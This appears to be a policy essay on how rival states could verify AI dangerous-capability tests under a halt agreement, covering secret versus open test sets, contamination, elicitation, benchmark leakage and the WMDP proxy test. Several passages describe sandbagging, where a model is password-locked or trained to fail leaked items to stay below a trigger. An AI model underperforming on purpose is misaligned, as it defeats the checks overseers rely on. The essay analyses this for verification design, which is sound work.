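# Secret tests and international verification: checking dangerous AI capabilities between rival states

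## What rivals would have to check, and what each would want to hide

Developers of artificial intelligence use capability tests, which many in the field call evaluations, to find out what their models can do. Each test is a set of tasks or questions that an examiner gives to a model. Some tests measure ordinary skills such as translation or programming. Others look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

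A dangerous AI capability in one country can harm people in another, so governments may come to want international rules about it. For example, two rival states could agree that each will stop training a model once a test shows that the model has the capability. Each state would then need to check the other's tests. That is awkward because the check requires both a model that one side guards closely and test questions that the other side may not want to show anyone.

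*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, defines verification as any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Here, the tested party is the state or developer whose model is being examined, and the checking party is the state or body that wants assurance about the model. The report calls them the Prover and the Verifier. Two rivals under one agreement would each play both roles.

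### How the halt would work

The states would have to settle four matters in advance:

- the capability that worries them, in a description close enough that both mean the same thing by it;
- a test for that capability;
- the trigger, which is the test result at which training has to stop;
- the duty to stop, including what exactly stops and who may allow it to start again.

Suppose two states, A and B, each train large models and agree that if a model correctly answers at least 600 of 1,000 questions on weapons knowledge, its developer must stop training. A then announces that its newest model got 540 right. B has to find out whether A reported the score truthfully and whether the score reflects what the model knows. A has the same problem with B's model, so describing one direction is enough.

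No agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China have so far agreed only to a dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury secretary expects the two sides to use it to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

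The timing of the test matters almost as much as the score. Developers can save intermediate versions of a model during training, and examiners could test each one. Harack and colleagues say this could make it possible to stop a training run when a dangerous capability emerges, but they also list drawbacks. Examiners would repeat the tests many times, so the tests would have to be quick, cheap and probably fully automatic. If the tests ran on the same machines as the training, the questions would be stored on the tested party's computers, and it might extract them. If the examiners moved each version to a separate site, transferring so much data would slow the training down. Testing only at the end avoids most of these problems, but then A could finish a forbidden model before B learned of it.

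B could not rely on A's word, because if A secretly passed 60% and carried on while B stopped, B would have fallen behind for nothing. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each gains by cheating on the other. Cooperation can last over repeated rounds if each player can detect the other's cheating. Harack and colleagues assume that the tested party wants to show its compliance but also looks for ways around the checks, and cheats wherever it expects to get away with it.

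### Terms

A test item is a question or task together with its answer or scoring rule. A harmless example is "A recipe for four people takes 300 grams of flour. How much does it take for six?", with the answer 450 grams. A test suite is the whole collection of items from which an examiner draws each test. A cookery school might keep a thousand such questions and use fifty of them in each term's test.

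Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data, by accident or design. If the flour question and its answer were on a web page in the training data, the model may reply "450 grams" without being able to scale any other recipe, which makes its score misleading. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of which safety research rivals could share, notes researchers' concern that contamination inflates scores.

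Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give. A model that gets a calculation wrong when it answers at once may get it right when the examiner asks it to work through the steps. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers have since added to their models' standing instructions.

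Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by the developer's design or by the model on its own. A developer might, for example, train a model to get every recipe question wrong unless the question contains a password. Harack and colleagues discuss this kind of password lock and think that ordinary elicitation might fail to find the hidden capability.

An information hazard is harm that can result when true information reaches people who could misuse it. For example, an accurate list of the houses on a street that are empty in August would be useful to a burglar, even though it would not interest most readers.

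### Three secrets

Checking A's score could expose the content of the test, the weights and code of A's model, and the detailed results.

Whoever wrote the 1,000 items has the most to lose from their release. Suppose B's weapons scientists wrote them. A question that separates a model with real weapons knowledge from one without it probably contains some of that knowledge, and the answer key contains more. Neither A nor B would want the items to reach a terrorist group. The questions may also reveal what B's scientists know. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information, and that tests of cyber-attack skill may too.

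They add that a test with a numerical score helps anyone trying to build the dangerous capability, because the score shows whether each attempt has brought them closer. A state that shared its weapons test to prevent a capability could end up helping others measure their progress toward it.

A's first concern is protecting its model's weights and code. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the model. Training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap, so a state that obtained the weights would have A's model without paying to train it. It could also alter the model, since small changes need relatively little computing power. B therefore has an interest in A's security too, because if A's model is close to the trigger, a thief who took the weights would not be bound by any agreement. Harack and colleagues think the algorithms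 in the code may be the most sensitive thing a state would have to declare, because they embody so many of its discoveries, and a rival could apply those discoveries to its own models.

A total score of 540 reveals fairly little, but a record of which items the model got right, and how it worded its answers, reveals a good deal. The correct answers are themselves hazardous, and a reader with enough of them could work out many of the questions, so B too has a reason to keep them secret.

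A particularly fears that B will use the test to explore more than the agreed capability. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the checking party slips in material that shows whether the model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern. The result would be irrelevant to weapons knowledge, but it could point to a weakness in A's armed forces. General-purpose models are especially exposed to this risk. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspecting a technology is more likely to reveal military vulnerabilities when civilian and military users have both built it deeply into their work. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies this argument to large general models.

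The total score alone can be sensitive. If A's model got only 120 items right, B would learn that A was far behind, which A would want to hide if it had been bluffing about its power.

### What B has to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three main difficulties in evaluating a rival's model: ensuring that the examiners have the correct model, that the process is secure for both parties, and that the evaluation is effective. For A's 540, B has to establish four separate facts.

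The test must measure the agreed capability. A thousand questions on the history of weapons treaties would produce a score, but it would not show whether the model could help build a weapon. Someone competent has to read the questions to judge whether they measure the right capability, and both states have to accept that judgement or read the questions themselves. A needs this openness as much as B does, because A will have to stop an expensive training run if the score comes out at 600.

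A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out its best performance. If A puts the questions to its model without making that effort, the model could score 540 when it is able to answer 700. B can hardly rely on A to try, because A benefits from a low score. But if B shares its own best methods, A may use them to improve its models, which is why Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive. However hard the examiners try, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

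A must not have known the test in advance, so the test has to be kept secret, above all from A. People usually worry about contamination because it raises scores, but under this agreement A wants a low score, so advance knowledge can distort the result in either direction. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items have leaked to A's developers.

- The items slip into the training data by accident and the model memorises all of them. A model that can answer 55% of the questions it has never seen will score 200 + 0.55 × 800 = 640, and A has to halt although the model's real ability is below the line.
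- A trains its model to fail the 200 items. A model that can answer 70% of the others will score 0.70 × 800 = 560, and A carries on although its real ability is well above the line.

Harack and colleagues warn that a test with public data may become useless because developers could teach to the test. But keeping the test secret conflicts with the first condition, because everyone who reads the items to judge them can also leak them.

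B needs to know that the examiners tested the model A is training or using, not a weaker one that A prepared for the test. Scher and Thiergart would settle this by checking that the weights and code in the evaluation match those in training or deployment. That requires A to be open in some way about the files it most wants to protect.

B must also check that A has no undeclared models. This is even harder, because no single demonstration can prove an absence the way it can prove a capability. Harack and colleagues offer a partial remedy by counting computing hardware. The supply of chips is finite, so the more of A's chips B can account for, the smaller any hidden training run can be. Secret chip production would make the count unreliable.

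Finally, B must check that A reported the result truthfully. The most convincing proof would be the full record of questions and answers, which B could mark again, but that record contains the hazardous answers and a detailed picture of A's model. Harack and colleagues sketch the opposite extreme, in which human assessors inside a site monitored by both states send out a single bit for each judgement, indicating whether the model complies. B then learns almost nothing it should not know, but it has to rely entirely on trust in what happened inside the site.

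### The transparency-security tradeoff

Harack and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, call the general form of this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to release enough information to show that it complies, but doing so may make it less secure. Inspectors visiting a military base to look at nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's weak points.

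The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would disclose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack him. The tradeoff also depends on how much a check reveals beyond compliance. A check that revealed only whether a state was complying might involve no tradeoff, but the methods states have considered in the past often showed the inspector much more than the agreement covered. Finally, it depends on what the rival can already find out alone, because a state loses nothing by showing an inspector what the rival's satellites have already photographed.

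A and B are in a poor position on each count. The information is among the most sensitive a state holds, and a weapons test with readable questions and answers exposes a very broad range of it. Satellites can show the rough size of a data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

They also face a difficulty that missile inspectors do not. An inspector can show the host the tape measure without changing the missile's length, but if B shows A the test questions, B can no longer rely on the answers. Harack and colleagues foresee the same problem in checks on a model's code. The checking party may be unable to persuade the other side that its test is reasonable without revealing all of it, and the other side can then prepare something that passes. Harack and colleagues expect a "dance" of proposals and counter-proposals, and do not know where it would end.

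They are still fairly hopeful, estimating that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. These researchers know the tools, but no pair of rival states has yet tested their judgement, which rests mostly on progress in hardware and security. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluations is still young, so evaluators may be unable to measure many important properties of a model even if engineers solve the security problems. Harack and colleagues recommend that states build verification systems as openly as possible, so that rivals and outside experts can look for faults, but keep at least some of the test questions private.

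## The case for secret tests held by each state

Harack and colleagues call for open verification systems, but they also propose that each major state should keep its own test questions secret from other states and the public. The hardware, software and inspection procedures would be open, and states might pay outsiders a bounty for each fault they find.

In the example of A and B, B would write its own 1,000 questions on weapons knowledge and put them to A's model on machines that both states had examined. A would test B's model in the same way with its own questions, and neither state would ever read the other's. B would then not have to rely on anyone else's scientists to choose good questions or on anyone else's guards to keep them secret.

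If other states join the agreement and bring their own tests, A has to get past several tests it has not read. Harack and colleagues give a general rule for independent checks: a cheat that gets past one check with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂ gets past both with probability p₁ × p₂. If those probabilities are 20% and 5%, the chance of getting past both is 1%.

Tests on the same subject are only partly independent, though. A model with a password lock on the whole subject of weapons would fail all of them. Secrecy keeps A from preparing for particular questions, but it doesn't help against such a model.

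### What happens to a test that developers have seen

Most of the evidence on leaks comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In the most tightly controlled experiment, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch and put between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test into each one's training text. The test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require the model to write out a solution. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, tiny by current standards.

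Models trained on up to ten copies of the problems did about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

The team then checked whether the models had learned any mathematics. They changed only the wording of the problems in one trial and only the numbers in another. Both times the scores fell back to those of the uncontaminated models, close to zero, because the contaminated models had memorised the solutions.

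Two other results suggest that a small accidental leak may do little harm. Further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and larger models lost their advantage more readily. Making the models choose their words more randomly also disrupted memorised answers, cutting scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about two in the others. But a developer who wants to spoil a test can choose how many copies of it to include in the training text. By the paper's figures, 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text.

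Nobody can tell from models this small what dose would matter in a model thousands of times larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) fills part of that gap by testing four base models that companies have released. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

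The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question and the reference answer both matched. They recovered 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a test of knowledge and common sense, from Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. From DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base they recovered 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This method may understate a model's ability, since the model might be able to solve a leaked item without having memorised it, but a drop as large as ERNIE's would matter a great deal to an agreement with a fixed trigger.

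Material that examiners never show a model can apparently reach it too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats an experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose grading rules the model does not see during the task. One task asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the grading program checks. In ordinary attempts, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be mistaken.

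Catching a leak afterwards is hard. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, compared how well 31 models predicted the original wording of two mathematics benchmarks with how well they predicted reworded versions. About half of the models seemed unusually familiar with the original wording of the practice problems that come with each benchmark, which developers are allowed to use for training. For the test questions themselves, Xu and colleagues could only point to suspicious items, such as 25 in the MATH test set for which one small model correctly completed every passage they sampled.

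Their method can also miss leaks. The training data for one of the models, Aquila2-34B, accidentally included the entire test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The item-by-item check missed this because the answers were formatted differently in the training data. The comparison between practice and test problems can also fail if both have leaked. B would be safer keeping its items from A than relying on detecting a leak later.

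Publication does not always spoil a test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, compared scores on its public and private questions for 47 model configurations. The scores correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. But according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), some popular model families were up to 13% less accurate on a non-public version of GSM8K. In both cases, researchers needed unpublished questions to find out whether the published ones still worked. This is a good reason to keep some questions private, even if most tests are open.

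All these studies looked for scores that were too high, whereas A would want a low one. None of the teams trained a model to fail leaked items on purpose, so the evidence for that danger is indirect. The danger is still plausible, because a model that can recite an item word for word can presumably also recognise it, and a developer could train the model to answer such items wrongly.

### Asking the question gives it away

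However well B guards its test items at home, it has to send them to A's model at some point. Outside examiners usually do this through an API, an online connection for sending questions and receiving answers. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the questions arrive there in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that this can compromise a test even if the developer has signed a contract and promised to keep no logs. The examiner has to trust the developer to keep the promise, and even an honest developer can accidentally include the data in later training.

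Researchers have unintentionally given developers a great deal of test material by running tests on their models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviews published research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which outsiders could use only through their developer. In about 42% of the papers, researchers had passed test data to the models, for a total of about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This does not prove that the developer trained on the samples, but Xu and colleagues warn that a provider could.

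Some test makers already withhold their best questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark with several sets of questions. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" set, because using the fully private set would have meant sending its questions through OpenAI's own system.

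B could avoid the API by running A's model on its own machines, but it would need the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside examiner who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. If companies won't give weights to examiners they work with, A is very unlikely to give them to B. Without a technical solution such as a secure enclave, B could use each test item only once before having to write a new one. Good items on weapons knowledge take scarce experts a long time to write, so B would soon run short.

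Scores also reveal information that A could exploit. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best. Under a halt agreement, A would look for the version with the lowest score, and it could do this without reading any questions. B would therefore have to limit how often A may take the test, which is hard to combine with testing every saved version of a model during training.

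### What the questions could teach

Contamination would be a reason to hide even a test on a harmless subject such as cooking. The items in a weapons test could also help someone build the weapon.

A useful test item has to be hard for people who lack the relevant know-how and manageable for those who have it, so experts writing one will look for the points where attempts usually go wrong. Bakers writing an exam to tell professionals from people who have only read cookbooks, for example, would ask about the moments when a loaf tends to fail, such as judging when the dough has risen enough. Anyone who found the exam and its answer key would have a short list of the steps that matter and a description of a good result at each one. The collection can be useful to them even if no single answer is secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give harmful content and contamination as the two reasons why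 examiners keep test sets private.

The best-known biological example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the test's questions as problems in troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. The test makers meant the questions to be impossible to find on the internet, and many depend on practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. An answer key to such questions would contain knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, which helps explain the worry about leaks.

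SecureBio's test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives test results for a model called Beam. That lowers the risk from a leak but limits what the score can show. The report treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge and warns against reading it as a measure of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the Beam developers also used, concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

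Under a halt agreement, a test score could force state A to stop a training run, so A would want questions close to the dangerous capability that the agreement names. Such questions could do more harm if they leaked. Test makers can also write publishable questions about a harmless neighbouring subject, but then the states have to agree on how well success in that subject predicts success in the dangerous one.

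Governments also have reason to keep their tests secret because the law may already classify what their experts know. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment and tried to get the models to reveal dangerous nuclear information.

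After a year of such work, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic explains that NNSA had to keep certain information classified, while the company had to protect its users' data. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. NNSA then compared the classifier's results with the correct labels. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic found that in real use it also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

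The case gives some support to both sides. NNSA helped build a working safeguard while keeping its most sensitive knowledge secret, so secrecy need not prevent cooperation. But the classifier recognises dangerous conversations and does not measure what a model can do. The agency and the company are also in the same country, and both wanted the classifier to work. A rival state would have no comparable reason to accept the agency's judgement that the labels were right.

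Researchers have often measured contamination, but no published study appears to have measured how much a leaked set of weapons questions would help someone who wanted to misuse it. A direct experiment would give the questions to one group of novices but not to another and compare their progress towards the weapon, and few institutions would allow that. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), a researcher named Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which biological data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and leave viral data out of training. She is talking about training data, but if experts have not settled which data are dangerous, they have probably not settled which test questions are.

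A state can reasonably act on the argument before anyone has measured the effect, because it cannot retract a published answer key. It should still specify which items it considers hazardous. Otherwise, "security" could become an excuse for hiding a test that is merely bad.

### "Who watches the watchers?"

Suppose B's test items have never leaked, and B has run them on A's model without A seeing them. The model scores 640 out of 1,000, above the trigger of 600. B trusts the result because its own scientists wrote the questions. A has seen only the score its rival reported, but is supposed to stop a very expensive training run because of it.

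A may reasonably suspect B of passing off easy general chemistry questions as weapons questions, in which case almost any capable model would pass the trigger. A may also suspect B of using the test to spy, as in the camouflage example. Reporting only a total score makes spying harder but does not prevent it. If B fills a tenth of the test with camouflage pictures and can roughly predict the model's score on the rest, B can learn a good deal from the total about how the model did on the pictures.

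The situation fits Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's formal definition of a mutual privacy problem, in which each party requires information that the other wants to keep private. Under their definition, assurances count as information. A requires an assurance that the questions measure weapons knowledge and nothing else, and it is hard to see how B could give one without showing what the questions contain. The secret national test protects B's privacy very well, but it leaves A's requirement unmet.

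A could insist that a program first inspect B's questions and report whether they keep to the subject. Somebody would then have to check that the program reported accurately, and somebody else would have to check whatever tools were used for that. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They say that a robust solution is beyond the scope of their report, but they suggest five partial ones.

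- **Neutral readers.** A state or institution outside the rivalry might be allowed to read material that A and B would never show each other. This would put human judgement back into the process, but it would also add to the number of people who have read hazardous questions. When Harack and colleagues discuss checks on a model's code, they warn that states may see a human reader as a substantial security problem, and they recommend using one sparingly. A neutral reader would also need enough weapons knowledge to judge the questions, and many neutral states have few such people.

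- **Public checking tools.** Engineers could publish programs and data for examining private tests. A simple tool might flag every item that contains a picture of military equipment. B could study the tool and write a probe that gets past it, which Harack and colleagues concede. They value the tools because they make cheating more difficult and more expensive.

- **Comparison between many private tests.** Several states could develop secret tests and secret checking tools, run them side by side and compare the results. If B's test gives 640 and four others give about 450, there is reason to look more closely at B's, perhaps with human readers. This works better against an unfair test than against a spying one. Twenty camouflage pictures among 1,000 items can change the score by at most two percentage points, which nobody would notice. Honest tests can also disagree, for example because one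 asks about planning and another about laboratory work.

- **Exchanging parts of the test.** B would declare exactly what its test is for and how it works. The checkers would then replace random parts of it with open material that the states had developed together. If the test behaved very differently afterwards, something would be wrong with the declaration. Harack and colleagues say that the declaration would have to be very precise for this to work. For weapons questions there is a further difficulty, because the open replacements would have to resemble the secret items closely, and items like that may be too dangerous to publish.

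- **Surprise checks.** B would describe its test in a strict format and fix the content with a cryptographic commitment before it saw the program that A would use to check it. If the test contained a probe, B would have to risk discovery or refuse a check that was plainly harmless, and either would embarrass it in front of the other states. But B learns how the program works once A has used it, and can prepare its next test accordingly. A would need a steady supply of new checking programs, each good for one use. Harack and colleagues add that an agreement could subject every test to all future checks as well, so that a dishonest author could never be sure of having got away with it.

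Combined, these measures might deter B from an obvious abuse, but they protect A much less if B is careful and the probe is small. Harack and colleagues also assume, when discussing checks on a model's code, that the tested party can refuse any check it finds suspicious. If the test were secret, A would have little basis for refusing, and B could not tell an honest refusal from an attempt to hide something.

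The case for secret tests is therefore stronger when B uses them to make its own decisions than when it uses them to force A to halt. B can use a secret test to decide whether to believe A's announced score of 540, ask for a further inspection or leave the agreement. A would still have to let B run the test, but only B would have to find it convincing. If the same test is to force A to halt, A has to find it convincing too.

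The states would also need a rule for when their secret tests disagree. If one positive result were enough to stop training, any member could halt a rival by writing a test that is easy to trigger. If every test had to be positive, a state could keep training as long as its model did not trigger the test of one friendly state. Under a majority rule, the members would argue instead about which states may vote. They could not settle the disagreement by comparing questions, because each has promised its own experts that nobody else will see the questions.

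## The case for open tests and open methods

If A and B could read each other's test questions, they could at least argue about the same text. A's leaders could also show the questions to their own ministries and developers when they had to justify halting a large training run.

An open test would also remove the suspicion of spying, because A could see that none of the items were camouflage pictures. A could run the test privately during training, notice that the score was approaching 600 and prepare for the halt. Other states could try the items on models that anyone may download, so everyone would know before signing what kind of model scores 300 and what kind scores 600.

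States have accepted intrusive checks on similar terms. Under the Open Skies Treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being photographed may inspect the aircraft before the flight. Test items are harder to inspect than cameras because reading an item can spoil it, but A's wish to examine the test is just as reasonable.

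### Errors in carefully made tests

A also has reason to fear honest mistakes. In 2026, audits of two respected benchmarks found far more mistakes than most users would have expected.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and small programs check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software developers had screened the tasks by hand. In February 2026 the company published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, the checking programs rejected correct solutions.

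Anyone could download the tasks and the checking programs, so outsiders could find the faults. But public access also let the material into training data, and the audit found that leading models had already been trained on some of the problems.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, computer-checkable math problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch published only a few as samples. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to most of the others and their solutions, but Epoch withheld some. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

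The two cases are strong evidence that experts make many mistakes when they write difficult test items. They are weaker evidence that outsiders catch what owners miss, because the organisation that released each test also published its correction. Both corrections came roughly a year and a half after release, so the public test was not corrected much sooner. Still, thousands of people used these benchmarks and complained about them. Few people would use a secret weapons test, so its authors would be under much less pressure to recheck it.

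### What the errors would do to a trigger at 60%

Suppose faulty marking rejects correct answers on a share *e* of the 1,000 items in B's test, and A's model can correctly answer a share *p* of all the items. The faulty items always count as wrong, so the model's score is *p* × (1 − *e*).

- If *e* is 16.4%, only 836 items can earn a point. This is the rate for SWE-bench Verified if the 82 faulty tasks are the only ones among the 500. A model would have to be able to answer 72% of the items before it scored 600. A's announced 540 would correspond to a real ability of 540 ÷ 836, or about 65%, so A should already have stopped.
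- If *e* is 42%, only 580 items can earn a point. A perfect model would score 580, and the trigger could never go off.

The second calculation is a worst case, because Epoch's figure covers every problem in which it addressed an error, and some of those errors may not affect whether correct answers are marked as correct. Errors can also raise a score. If the 164 faulty items accepted any answer, a model that could answer 52% of the rest would reach 600, and A would have to halt it even though it was really below the line.

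Adding more items to a test reduces the effect of luck on a score but does not correct for faulty marking. A model with a real ability of 60% will usually score within 3 percentage points of that on 1,000 items and within about 14 points on 50. Faulty marking in 16.4% of the items would lower the same model's expected score to about 50% on a test of any length.

A will look hardest for errors when its model is close to the trigger, and B will then suspect every complaint. Whether or not they publish the items, the states would do better to set a period for objections before the test counts, and to agree on how they will recalculate old scores if someone finds an error later. The SWE-bench audit suggests starting with the items that strong models keep failing, because those items may be wrong rather than hard.

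### What the states could open without the dangerous items

Much of what A needs to know about a test is in its method. The states could publish most of the method and still keep the live test items secret, as the following division shows.

| Part of the test | What the states could publish | What they might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the capability | Whom the model would be helping, with which stage of the work, and what counts as success | The technical steps that experts consider hardest |
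| Rules for writing items | The writers' qualifications, the number of items on each topic and the checks on each item | The sources that the writers used |
| Scoring method | How markers award points and settle disagreements | The answer key |
| Human baselines | Who took the test, how long they had, which tools they used and how they scored | Their written answers |
| Elicitation effort | Staff hours, computing budget, number of attempts and whether examiners may retrain the model | Prompts and methods that would improve a rival's models |
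| Sample items | Harmless questions in the same format | The items in use |

A cookery school could describe its exam without publishing the questions. It could say that candidates must work out a quantity after the number of guests changes, that markers accept any answer within five grams, and that last year's apprentices got 70% right in twenty minutes without a calculator. A baker who had never seen the exam could then object that a five-gram margin is reasonable for flour but far too large for saffron.

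The human baseline matters especially for choosing a trigger, because a score of 60% can't be interpreted without one. On SecureBio's virology test, a trigger at 60% would be almost three times the experts' average. On an easier test, first-year students might reach 60%, and a halt at that level would stop nearly every modern model.

The states should also publish the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion about danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose this for domestic regulation. Evaluators usually think of ways in which a model could cause harm, devise safer stand-in tasks, called proxies, and see whether the model can do them. A reassuring result therefore depends on at least three assumptions, which developers would have to state and defend:

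- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy must also fail at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failure at the proxy proves little.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. For misuse, this may require giving them a version without safety training and permission to train it further, which members of the public would not have.

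For an early warning, the states could set the trigger on a skill they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They would then have to argue that the first skill is necessary for the second, and that enough training lies between the two for examiners to notice in time. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or even knowing whether it exists.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, and the justifications for them, wherever this is safe, and to have outside experts judge them. A justification that revealed a new route to harm, for example, would have to stay private. They would also halt development when the justifications are inadequate, even if the test found nothing. That rule would be hard to apply between A and B, because Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions cannot be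 well justified at present. B could therefore reject anything A wrote and demand a halt on that ground alone. They think the assumptions are easier to defend for human misuse than for harm that a model causes by itself, which helps a little with a weapons test.

A more detailed standard already exists for the report that accompanies a result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It asks developers to explain how the test relates to a threat, how its makers built it, how the examiners elicited the model's ability, how the model and the human baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers can fill in a three-page template.

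STREAM lets an outsider judge the quality of a test without reading all its items. If A reported in this way, B could see whether A had made one attempt or fifty at each question, and whether the baseline came from specialists or students. But A would write the whole report, and an outsider can spot an omission far more easily than a false statement.

### WMDP, a published substitute for a dangerous test

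Some researchers have gone further and published the test questions themselves, after removing the dangerous ones. The best-known attempt is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security that Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024 with *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge, and they also used it to test a method for removing such knowledge from models.

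To limit the hazard, the experts aimed their questions at knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Before publication, the team also strictly filtered the questions to remove sensitive information and took account of export-control rules that restrict the sharing of some technical knowledge.

Anyone can therefore read WMDP, criticise it and run it, which is what A would want from B's test. WMDP works less well as a trigger for halting models. In the original paper, Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, scored about 64% on the biology questions, and GPT-4 scored about 82%. A rule that halted models scoring 60% or more on those questions would have stopped both in 2024, when few people would have called a model of Zephyr's size a weapons risk.

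If a proxy test is well chosen, a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a pass shows only that the model can answer questions on related material. A halt agreement relies on passes, because a high score forces A to stop.

The multiple-choice format adds to the problem. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that language models could pick the right answer to roughly a third of WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone. WMDP's developers had experts review the questions, but reviewers who know a subject tend to read the question first and may not notice that the options give the answer away. Other researchers could find the fault because the questions were public.

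WMDP is still useful for comparing versions of a model, or for checking whether an attempt to remove knowledge has worked. A very low score is also still informative if the model isn't deliberately underperforming. But a high score is weak evidence about whether today's leading models could help someone build a weapon. A would also have had more than two years to train on the questions, or to train a model to fail them.

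### What the United States and China have agreed to exchange

The most open arrangement that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have publicly discussed is an expected exchange of best practices, which would cover methods for testing models before their release. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, a week before President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen.

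China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Later that month the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

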